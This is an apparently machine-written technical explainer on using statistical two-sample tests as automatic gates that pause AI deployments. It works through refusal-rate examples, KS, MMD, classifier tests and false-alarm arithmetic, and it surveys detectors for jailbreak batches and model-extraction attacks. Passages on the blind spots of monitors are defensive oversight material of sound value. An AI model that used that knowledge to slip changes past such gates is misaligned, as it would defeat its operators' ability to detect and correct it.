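# Statistical tests for distribution shift as automatic gates on AI deployment

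## What is an automatic statistical gate on deployment?

An automatic statistical gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that keeps an AI system in use or stops it depending on the result of a statistical test. The test compares recent data from the system with data from a period or version that the operator judged acceptable. If the difference is larger than chance would readily produce, the gate halts the system, restores an earlier version or restricts its use until someone has investigated.

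Suppose a company offers the public a language model, which writes text in reply to requests and refuses some of them, such as requests for help with a crime. In the test period before the company approved it, the model refused 200 of 10,000 requests, or 2%. The company now draws 1,000 requests at random from each day's traffic and counts the refusals. About 20 would match the test period. If the count is 17 one day and 24 the next, chance variation in which requests arrive explains the difference. Chance would very rarely produce a count of 45, so on a day with that many refusals the company's software, which acts as the gate, withdraws the model the same night. A faulty update may have made the model refuse harmless questions, or many new users may be asking for things it rightly refuses. The company can't tell which from the count alone. A count of only 3 would also trigger the gate, and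 might be more worrying, because the model might be answering requests it should refuse.

### The five parts of a gate

Before the first comparison, the operator of such a gate has to choose the quantity to measure, the reference sample, the batch to compare with it, the test and its significance level, and the action the gate will trigger.

The quantity in the example is a yes or no for each reply. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case as a function that gives each prompt and reply a score between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds other candidates, including corrections by human users and the error rate within one group of users. Some of these quantities arrive late. An operator can see a refusal at once, but may learn only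 months later whether a prediction about a loan was right. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) handles this with two clocks. Quantities that require the correct answer, which machine learning researchers call the label, lag by the label delay, while quantities computed from the inputs alone are available immediately. A gate on accuracy therefore cannot react to a change until labels for the affected predictions arrive.

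In the example, the reference sample is the 10,000 requests from the test period, and the batch is the day's 1,000 requests. Each run of the test on a new batch is called a look. The gate uses a two-sample test, which judges whether two samples could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same pattern of how often each value occurs. The operator chooses a significance level, alpha, which limits how often the gate may pause a system that has not changed. With alpha at 0.05, a standard test for two proportions makes the gate pause at 30 or more refusals, or at 11 or fewer.

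Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish four actions a gate can take, which are to continue, retrain the model on recent data, alert a person, or roll back to the previous model. Xie also mentions suspending a single feature. An alert alone does not pause deployment, since the current model keeps serving users. Retraining is risky if an upstream fault is feeding the model wrong values, because the data look as though the world has changed and the retrained model learns the fault. Rolling back is safer in that case, but *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that the older model may depend on older definitions and transformations of its input data, which the operator must then also restore.

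### Before release and during use

A gate before release compares a candidate version with the current one. Engineers commonly collect the data in one of two ways. In a shadow deployment, the candidate processes live requests but users never see its replies. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the candidate while the rest keep the old version. Both versions face requests from the same days, so a holiday or news event changes both samples and has little effect on the difference between them. Richter and colleagues go further by giving both models identical prompts.

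A new version of a model is supposed to differ from the old one, so with enough data, a test for any difference at all would block nearly every update. The operator can instead measure something the update should not have changed, or allow a stated tolerance. Richter and colleagues build such a tolerance into their test. They have in mind a company that keeps training an approved model and wants to know about drastic changes in areas unrelated to the intended changes.

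Checking every candidate can also worsen overall performance. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy in which each retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary, using eight real data streams and five partly artificial ones. They scored it by correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining counted for no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. Presumably the canary held back useful updates more often than it stopped bad ones. But the experiment weighted every error equally, so it is weak evidence about systems in which a single bad release could do serious harm.

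A gate during use compares today's batch with the reference period to catch changes that nobody planned or noticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the replies of the company's Claude models in 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but the company found their reports hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. A statistical test can separate a real change from normal variation, but only if it measures the right thing in the right place. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later episode, which ended in April 2026, to three changes in the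 company's programming tool and related products. The API, through which other companies' software reaches the models, was unaffected, so a gate that watched only the API would have had nothing to detect.

Outsiders can also run a gate while a model is in use. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats identifying the model behind a commercial service as a two-sample problem. The auditor compares the service's outputs with reference outputs from the intended model.

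### Three kinds of shift

During use the reference sample lies in the past, and everything that has changed since then can enter the comparison. Researchers sort these changes with a little notation. Let X be the input to a model and Y the correct output, and let P(Y|X) be the probability of each correct output given the input. The joint distribution of the two then splits in two ways, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out:

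P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In an input shift, also called covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) give flu season as an example in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. More patients have flu in winter, but a patient with flu has the same symptoms as before.

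The third possibility, usually called concept drift, is that the relation between inputs and correct outputs, P(Y|X), changes while the distribution of inputs, P(X), does not. A new medical guideline can cause this, because the same patient with the same readings should now get a different recommendation.

A gate can easily miss concept drift. If the distribution of inputs stays the same and nobody changes the model, the distribution of outputs stays the same too, so a gate that measures either will detect no shift. Suppose criminals discover a use for information that had seemed harmless. The right response to certain requests has changed, but the model keeps answering them and its refusal rate stays at 2%. To detect the change, a gate must measure correctness, which requires fresh labels.

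All three definitions assume that the model is fixed. Xie notes that drift in a deployed language model can also arise in the model itself, the documents it retrieves, its tools or the policy that governs refusals. Chauvin and colleagues list further training, compression of the model to save money, edits to its standing instructions, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. Such changes alter the distribution of refusals even when the users and the correct answers stay the same. An operator can isolate these changes by sending the system the same prompts every day, but those prompts won't show what real users do.

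### The vocabulary of the test

The test starts from a null hypothesis, which for a gate is usually the assumption that the batch and the reference sample come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were true. In the refusal example, 24 refusals in a batch give a p-value of about 0.39, 31 give about 0.02, and 45 give less than one in a million. When the p-value is at or below alpha, the test rejects the null hypothesis and the gate pauses the system. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against confusing alpha, which is fixed as part of the design, with the p-value, which is unknown until the data are collected.

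A gate makes a Type I error, here a false pause, when its test rejects although nothing has changed. It makes a Type II error when the test fails to reject although something has changed. Power is the probability of detecting a real change at one look, and it depends on the size of the shift. The gate in the example would have about a 53% chance of pausing on a given day if the true refusal rate rose from 2% to 3%, and about a 96% chance if it rose to 4%. A stricter alpha makes false pauses rarer but, with the same amount of data, lowers the power. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) compared this choice to the old problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose, neither of which can be determined mathematically.

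These figures also assume that the observations within each sample are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that one observation carries no information about another and all of them come from the same distribution. Requests are not independent when, for example, one user rephrases a refused request fifteen times. Dolin and colleagues assume i.i.d. observations only within each period, because the test is meant to detect whether the distribution differs between periods. Even this weaker assumption is doubtful for language models, because users adapt their requests to earlier replies.

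### How to read the result

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that nothing has changed. That chance also depends on how often real shifts occur. Suppose the true refusal rate is 3% on 10 days in every 1,000 and 2% on the rest. With a power of 53%, the gate pauses on about 5 of the 10 changed days. With alpha at 0.05, it may also pause on about 50 of the 990 unchanged days. After a pause, the chance that nothing has changed is therefore around 90%.

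The p-value also isn't the probability that the system is safe. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed since the reference period, so a model that was dangerous then can stay exactly as dangerous and produce high p-values for years. A very low p-value doesn't necessarily signal danger either, because a test can pick up very small changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test on the probabilities that a model assigns to its output, which detected changes as small as a single step of further training. A rejection may also have nothing to do with the model. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once, so the user with fifteen rephrased requests could cause a pause alone.

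Such misreadings are common among experts. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

In 2016, the American Statistical Association advised against basing business or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold (Wasserstein and Lazar, *The ASA Statement on p-Values*). An automatic gate makes deployment decisions this way. The objection has less force here than against a scientific claim, because a pause is provisional and an investigation follows it. Neyman and Pearson in fact proposed their tests as rules of behaviour that keep errors rare over many uses but establish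 nothing about a single case.

The same caution applies when the gate stays open, because a non-significant result does not show that nothing changed. If the true refusal rate is 3%, the gate in the example still lets the model through on almost half of all days. The batch with 24 refusals has a p-value of 0.39, but its 95% confidence interval (the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.4, which would be a 70% increase in refusals. It would help operators if the gate recorded this interval as well as "pass". In research with Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval.

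## How does a two-sample test decide whether to pause?

A two-sample test computes a p-value by first reducing the two samples to a single number, the test statistic, which tends to grow as the samples differ more. This is easy for the refusal gate, because the statistic is a difference between two rates and textbook formulas show how much it varies by chance. When each observation is a score, a paragraph or an image, two samples can differ in many more ways, so the operator has to choose which kind of difference the statistic measures.

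### A p-value from shuffling

A permutation test produces a p-value for almost any statistic without a formula for how much that statistic varies by chance. Suppose a second AI model scores each reply for rudeness. Three replies from the reference period scored 1, 2 and 4. Three replies from today scored 3, 5 and 6, which total 14.

If nothing has changed, any three of these six scores were equally likely to be today's. There are 20 ways to choose three scores out of six:

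| Today's total | Possible scores for today | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4-5-6 | 1 |
| 14 | 3-5-6 | 1 |
| 13 | 2-5-6, 3-4-6 | 2 |
| 12 | 1-5-6, 2-4-6, 3-4-5 | 3 |
| 11 | 1-4-6, 2-3-6, 2-4-5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1-3-6, 1-4-5, 2-3-5 | 3 |
| 9 | 1-2-6, 1-3-5, 2-3-4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1-2-5, 1-3-4 | 2 |
| 7 | 1-2-4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1-2-3 | 1 |

Two of the 20 groupings give a total of 14 or more, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only increases in rudeness. With three replies on each side, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which occurs when today's three scores are the three highest. A gate with alpha at 0.01 could therefore never fire, however rude the replies became. If the gate also counts decreases, the smallest p-value is 2/20, so it could not fire at an alpha of 0.05 either. With five replies on each side, there are 252 groupings,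 and the smallest one-sided p-value falls to about 0.004.

Real batches allow too many groupings to list, so software shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 999 times, and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The p-value is then (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that gave a statistic at least as large as the original. This p-value also has a minimum, 1/(1 + B), so with 99 shuffles it cannot fall below 0.01, whatever the size of the batch.

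The argument for shuffling depends on the observations being exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. This can fail if one user wrote several of the requests. An operator who can generate as much reference data as needed can instead measure directly how much the statistic varies when nothing has changed. *Model Equality Testing* did this by drawing 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference model and recomputing the statistic for each pair.

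### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The total in the example would miss a change that made some replies ruder and others more polite. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of scores. It uses the empirical distribution function F(z), which is the share of a sample that scores z or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two functions:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_batch(z)|

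In the example, two of the three reference replies score 2 or less, but none of today's do, so the gap at 2 is 2/3. The gap falls to 1/3 at 3 and returns to 2/3 at 4, where all the reference replies but only one of today's score 4 or less. It is 1/3 at 5 and 0 at 6, where both functions have reached 1. The largest gap, D, is therefore 2/3. Of the 20 groupings, 12 have a D at least that large, so the p-value is 0.60. A two-sided test on the total would give 0.20 for the same six scores. With three observations on each side, D can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the KS test treats many groupings as equally extreme.

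With larger samples this coarseness matters less, and a standard formula replaces the shuffling. For continuous scores and alpha at 0.05, the test rejects when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), where n and m are the two sample sizes. With 10,000 reference replies and 1,000 in the batch, the threshold is about 0.045. The formula is a poor choice for a yes-or-no quantity such as refusal. D would then be the difference in refusal rates, and the day's refusals would have to rise from the usual 20 to about 66 before the gate paused deployment, compared with 30 under the test for two proportions.

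The KS test is also poor at detecting changes at the extremes of the distribution, which is a serious drawback for safety. Suppose 2% of replies change from slightly toxic to extremely toxic. The true gap between the two functions is then at most 0.02, less than half the threshold, no matter how bad those replies are. When rare events matter most, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails.

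### Maximum mean discrepancy

The KS test needs observations that can be ordered from low to high, which paragraphs and images can't be. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a measure of how similar two observations are, called the kernel and written k(x, y). If the two samples come from the same distribution, observations should on average be as similar between the samples as within them. MMD measures how far the average similarity between the samples falls below the average similarity within them.

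Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give an unbiased estimate of its square. For reference observations x₁ to xₘ and batch observations y₁ to yₙ, it is:

MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between the samples. The within-sample averages leave out comparisons of an observation with itself, because including these would overstate how similar the observations in a sample are. As a result, the estimate can fall below zero, although the true value cannot.

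A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between x and y. The kernel equals 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ = 2, rudeness scores that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.88, and scores that differ by 5 have a similarity of 0.04. For the six scores in the example, the average similarity is 0.605 within each sample and 0.500 between them, so the estimate of MMD² is 0.605 + 0.605 − 2 × 0.500, or about 0.21. Four of the 20 groupings give an estimate at least that large, so the p-value is 0.20.

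If σ is far too small, each observation resembles only itself, so the similarities and the statistic are all close to zero. If σ is very large, all observations resemble each other, and the test does little more than compare averages. A common rule, which *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes as the median heuristic, sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of observations, which is 2 in the example. This rule is only a convenience, and a test that uses it can miss changes much finer than the typical distance between observations.

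The form of the kernel also affects which changes the test can detect. A linear kernel, which multiplies the two observations together, gives an MMD of zero whenever the averages are equal. If the judge's scores went from all 3s to half 1s and half 5s, a linear kernel would miss the change. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance. A kernel is called characteristic if the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) also lists the inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels.

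A characteristic kernel guarantees detection only as the samples grow without limit. Gretton and colleagues show that, for samples of a fixed size, no two-sample test is guaranteed to detect every difference. To apply their construction to a gate, suppose someone replaced all of a service's traffic with requests drawn at random, with replacement, from a stored list of a million genuine earlier requests. The distribution would have changed radically, because no new requests would arrive. But a batch of 1,000 would contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and such a batch looks exactly like 1,000 genuine requests.

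### The classifier test

Another way to compare complicated data is to train a classifier, a model that sorts observations into categories, to tell the two samples apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label every reference observation 0 and every batch observation 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them together and set some aside.
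3. Train the classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the observations set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% that guessing would give.

If the two distributions are the same, an observation carries no information about its label, so a classifier's expected accuracy on held-out data is 50%. Accuracy reliably above 50% therefore means that the distributions differ. Accuracy must be measured on held-out data because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and label them almost perfectly even when nothing has changed. Equal numbers matter too, because with 10,000 reference observations and 1,000 from the batch, a classifier that always answered "reference" would be right 91% of the time.

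The p-value is the probability of labelling at least as many observations correctly by tossing a fair coin for each one. With 1,000 held-out observations and alpha at 0.05, the gate pauses when the classifier labels 527 or more correctly. Even an accuracy of 53% is evidence of a real difference here, although probably a small or rare one. An accuracy of 50% is harder to interpret, because the samples may be alike or the classifier may have failed to learn how they differ.

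Observations used to train the classifier can't be used in the final comparison. If the classifier's long-run accuracy would be 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula implies that the test would detect the difference about 94% of the time with 1,000 held-out observations, but only about 41% of the time with 200. A more flexible classifier might be more accurate, but it would need more training data. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the method is unsuitable for small data sets for this reason, and counting right and wrong answers also reduces the test's power. A correct answer counts the same whether the classifier was confident or lucky.

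The classifier test nevertheless performed well when Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers from a machine learning conference by topic, such as Bayesian methods against deep learning, with 138 to 394 test examples per comparison. In all five comparisons of different topics, the classifier test had a power of 1.00, while the full version of MMD ranged from 0.88 to 1.00. The classifier also helps an operator investigate a pause, because the batch observations it labels most confidently are those that least resemble the reference period, and the operator can read those first.

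### What to feed the test

All these tests can run on the raw data or on a summary of it. If the same procedure summarizes both samples and the summaries differ in distribution, the raw data must differ in distribution too. But every choice of summary hides some changes, because the raw data can change in ways that don't affect the distribution of the summaries.

A test on raw data can in principle detect any change, but irrelevant detail can make the change harder to find. *Model Equality Testing* considers a kernel, or measure of similarity, that checks only whether two texts are identical. This kernel could detect any difference given enough data, but a small sample of long replies may contain no identical texts. The paper's preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt contain the same token, meaning a word or a piece of one. With 25 prompts and an average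 of ten replies to each, it detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a model whose internal numbers had only been rounded to 16 bits. In an audit of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11.

A later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), got weaker results when it applied the same method to compressed versions of smaller models. Power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to alpha (0.05). The audit also found large MMD values between copies of the same model running on different software. A gate on raw outputs can therefore miss a changed model, or pause deployment when only the software running the model has changed.

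For text, the test can compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model, the encoder, computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This lets the test compare meaning rather than exact wording, but it misses any distinction that the embeddings don't capture. If the encoder gives nearly the same list to careful and reckless questions about a medicine, a shift from careful questions to reckless ones will barely change the test's result.

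Outputs of the deployed model, such as its refusals or the probabilities it assigns to each diagnosis, are easy to collect and close to what users experience. But a test on outputs can't detect changes in the inputs that don't affect those outputs. For example, if a medical model is equally confident about clear and blurred scans, testing its confidence would not reveal that a clinic's scanner had broken and was blurring its scans.

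Judge scores are narrower still. A judge that scores only rudeness will give a good score to a polite reply that recommends a dangerous dose. The judge is also a model that can change. If its supplier updates it, today's scores and the reference scores come from different versions, and the gate may pause a system whose behavior hasn't changed. The operator can avoid this by rescoring the stored reference replies with the new judge.

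Testing several summaries separately can miss a change in the relationship between them. Suppose half of a service's requests are in English and half in French, and the model refuses 2% of each. After an update, it refuses 4% of the French requests and none of the English ones. The overall refusal rate is still 2% and the mix of languages is the same, so separate tests on refusal rate and language would miss the change. A joint test on language and refusal could detect it.

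### *Failing Loudly*

The standard early comparison of these choices is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019). Its main experiments used small images from two ten-category datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). The researchers compared an unaltered set of images with an altered one and recorded how often each method rejected at an alpha of 0.05. They simulated ten shifts, including three strengths of random noise, three strengths of rotation, movement and zoom, the removal of images from one category, and tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 altered images, except that MMD stopped at 1,000 because its computation grows with the square of the sample size.

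For summaries with several dimensions, the researchers either ran MMD on all the dimensions together or ran a KS test on each one. Many KS tests give many chances of a false rejection, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. With 32 dimensions, a single test has to reach a p-value below about 0.0016. (A permutation test with 500 shuffles could never do so.)

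The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected, averaged over both collections.

| Summary and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from an image classifier, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
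| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Predicted categories, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses each image, here to 32 numbers. The untrained one used random settings. The best method overall used the probabilities that an ordinary trained image classifier assigned to each object category. This is convenient for operators, who can use a classifier they already run to detect shift. Detection was much worse when the test used only the category the classifier chose. The classifier test performed poorly with 100 images or fewer but caught up with larger samples.

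Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction, which surprised the researchers. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) similarly found that tests built from one-dimensional comparisons were about as sensitive as multivariate tests and required much less computation, both on artificial data with up to 100 dimensions and on simulated particle physics data.

The percentages depend heavily on which shifts the researchers chose. The best method detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time even with 10,000 images, but detected strong noise every time. A different mix of shifts could change the ranking. None of the data was text. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that it is easy to construct shifts that leave a given summary unchanged. They thought such shifts very unlikely to arise by accident and did not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attacks.

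The tests detected a shift between the training and test images in the unaltered MNIST data, although the split was supposedly random. The 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, and a KS test on the 6s alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference was harmless, but a gate that used the training images as its reference could have paused deployment on the first day.

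### Testing batches of prompts

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies a two-sample test to the queries that a commercial language model receives, to find customers who are trying to build a copy of the model. Each of their queries can look ordinary, but together they may differ from normal traffic. The detector uses MMD to compare the embeddings of 1,500 queries at a time with those of past benign queries. It averages Gaussian kernels at half, one, two and four times the median bandwidth, so that no single choice of σ decides the result.

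Liu and colleagues set the threshold without any examples of attacks, by comparing benign batches with one another 1,000 times and taking the value that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. On 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, the detector flagged every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker. It flagged 93.7% of batches when the attacker's share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5% (75 of 1,500 queries).

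Only 0.3% of benign batches set off a false alarm, although the threshold was designed to allow 5%. This is probably because the detector averages each new batch's score over 20 reference batches, which makes the score vary less than the single-comparison scores used to set the threshold. A threshold based on scores averaged the same way would probably have caught more of the diluted attacks, but also raised more false alarms.

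The false-alarm rate would probably also be higher in practice. The benign batches and reference queries in the test came from a random split of the same collections, so normal use did not change between them. Real traffic changes with school terms, product launches and the news, and MMD on embeddings would detect those changes too.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, replaces the embeddings with the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The test is meant to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The paper cites evidence that attackers can get past even the strongest filters that check one prompt at a time, so it tests whether a whole batch deviates from benign traffic. Like Liu and colleagues' detector, it needs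 only a reference sample free of attacks.

The method is distinctive because it searches for the features of the hidden states that separate the batch from the reference sample, instead of fixing them in advance. It calibrates the test to control its false-alarm rate, then reports those features and an anomaly score as a starting point for an investigator. On a set of jailbreaks against a Llama 3 model, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also showed that the jailbreaks formed two groups in almost perpendicular directions, which contradicts the idea that a single direction in the hidden states governs refusal.

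Hidden states may preserve distinctions that a general-purpose encoder loses, since the model uses them to produce its reply. But only someone with access to the model's internals can run a gate that uses hidden states. The same prompt also produces different hidden states after a model update, so the operator has to run the reference prompts through the new version before comparing new prompts with them.

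## How often will the gate pause a system that has not changed?

A gate that runs its test once a day with alpha at 0.05 will pause an unchanged system about 18 times a year (365 × 0.05 = 18.25). If it ran the test every hour, it would pause the system about 438 times. Alpha limits the chance of a false pause on a single test, so the yearly number depends on how often the test runs.

This arithmetic assumes that every look uses a fresh batch, independent of the earlier ones, and that the reference sample is large enough that its sampling error is negligible. It also assumes that the test rejects exactly as often as alpha allows, but some tests reject less often. For example, the refusal gate pauses at 30 or more refusals in 1,000 requests, or at 11 or fewer. If the true rate is 2%, this happens on about 4.1% of days, which gives 15 false pauses a year instead of 18.

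### The wait for a false pause

The average run length, L, is the expected number of looks until the first false alarm. The first look counts as one, and with probability 1 − α it raises no alarm and L more looks are expected. This gives L = 1 + (1 − α)L, so L = 1/α, or 20 looks when α is 0.05.

Waits vary widely around this mean. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) gives their standard deviation as √(1 − α)/α, which is 19.5 looks here, almost as large as the mean. One gate in 20 pauses at its first look, and about half have paused by the 14th. The chance of at least one false pause in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. But about 5% of gates run for 60 days without one, and their operators might wrongly conclude that false pauses are rare.

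*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proves that the average run length is at least 1/α if the chance of a false alarm at each look is at most α, whatever happened at earlier looks. If the looks can depend on one another in any way, the guaranteed minimum falls to (1 + 1/α)/2, which is 10.5 looks at α = 0.05.

A daily gate needs an alpha of 1/365, or about 0.0027, to average one false pause a year. At that level, a given year has a 63% chance of at least one false pause and a 26% chance of two or more. Factories have long used almost the same level. A traditional control chart signals an alarm when a measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its usual mean, and *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives the false-alarm probability as 0.0027 for normally distributed data.

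The same alpha can cause far too many false alarms in a process that is tested more often. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that takes 30 groups of temperature measurements an hour. At an alpha of 0.0027 per group, a false alarm would occur about every 12.3 hours of production. An operator should therefore decide how many false pauses a year are tolerable and divide that by the number of tests a year to get the alpha for each test.

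The time lost also depends on how long each pause lasts. If the gate runs no tests during a pause, the system runs for an average of 20 days between pauses. With two-day pauses, it is unavailable for 2/22 of the time, or about 9%. With week-long pauses, it is unavailable for 26%. Reducing alpha to 0.0027 cuts the loss from two-day pauses to about 0.5%, but an operator who could investigate within an hour would lose only 0.2% even at 0.05.

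### When the actual rate differs from the planned one

Some popular monitoring rules have no alpha. One uses the population stability index (PSI), which sorts the values from two samples into bins. For each bin, it multiplies the difference between the two samples' shares by the logarithm of their ratio, then adds up the results. Many companies raise an alarm when the total exceeds 0.2, whatever the size of the batch.

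In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features, drawing every daily batch from the reference distribution. With 50 people in each batch, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. The average number of days with an alarm fell to 29 with batches of 100, 12.2 with 150 and 1.6 with 200. Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for one feature, where n is the batch size, or 0.18 for a batch of 50, which is just below the alarm threshold.

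With alpha at 0.05, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised alarms on an average of 0.4 days or fewer out of 30. A single test with an actual false alarm rate of 5% would average 1.5 days, so here too the nominal setting did not reliably predict the actual rate. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

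Operators can instead set the threshold by simulation. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, did this for a detector that compares a sliding window of recent observations with a reference sample. Successive windows share most of their data, so the chance of a first false alarm changes as the window moves. They simulated many streams without a shift and set a separate threshold for each early step, using only the streams that had not yet triggered an alarm. This kept the chance of a false alarm constant from step to step.

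In tests on artificial data, the average wait for a false alarm was within about 1% of the target, while two earlier methods typically missed it by 15% to 25%. Cobb and colleagues also tested the method on tissue scans. They aimed for a false alarm every 5,000 scans and got one every 4,949. When the scans began to come from an unfamiliar hospital, the detector raised the alarm after an average of 52.8 scans.

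### Several monitors on one gate

An operator may want to monitor refusals, toxicity, response length and several other quantities at once. If ten independent monitors each use an alpha of 0.05 and any one of them can pause the system, the chance of a false pause at one look is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The average run length falls from 20 looks with one monitor to 2.5 with ten.

With the Bonferroni correction, each of the ten monitors uses an alpha of 0.005. The probability of at least one false alarm is no greater than the sum of the monitors' separate false-alarm probabilities. If each test is valid, the combined false-alarm rate therefore cannot exceed 10 × 0.005, or 0.05, whether or not the monitors are independent.

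The Šidák correction sets the level c of each monitor by solving 1 − (1 − c)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives c = 0.00512. The overall false-alarm rate is exactly 5% when the monitors are independent and each test uses its full level. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) notes that the correction also keeps the rate to at most 5% for two-sided tests on jointly normal statistics, even correlated ones. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, warns that it can allow too many false alarms in other cases, roughly when the p-values are negatively correlated. But with ten monitors, the rate cannot exceed 10 × 0.00512, or 5.12%. Both the benefit and the risk of choosing Šidák over Bonferroni are tiny here.

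Positive dependence matters more because it can make Bonferroni much stricter than necessary. If all ten monitors measured nearly the same thing and always raised alarms together, the false-alarm rate would be 5% without correction and 0.5% with Bonferroni. The correction also reduces power. At a level of 0.005, the refusal monitor needs 34 refusals to signal an increase, and its chance of catching a rise from 2% to 3% at one look drops from 53% to about 25%.

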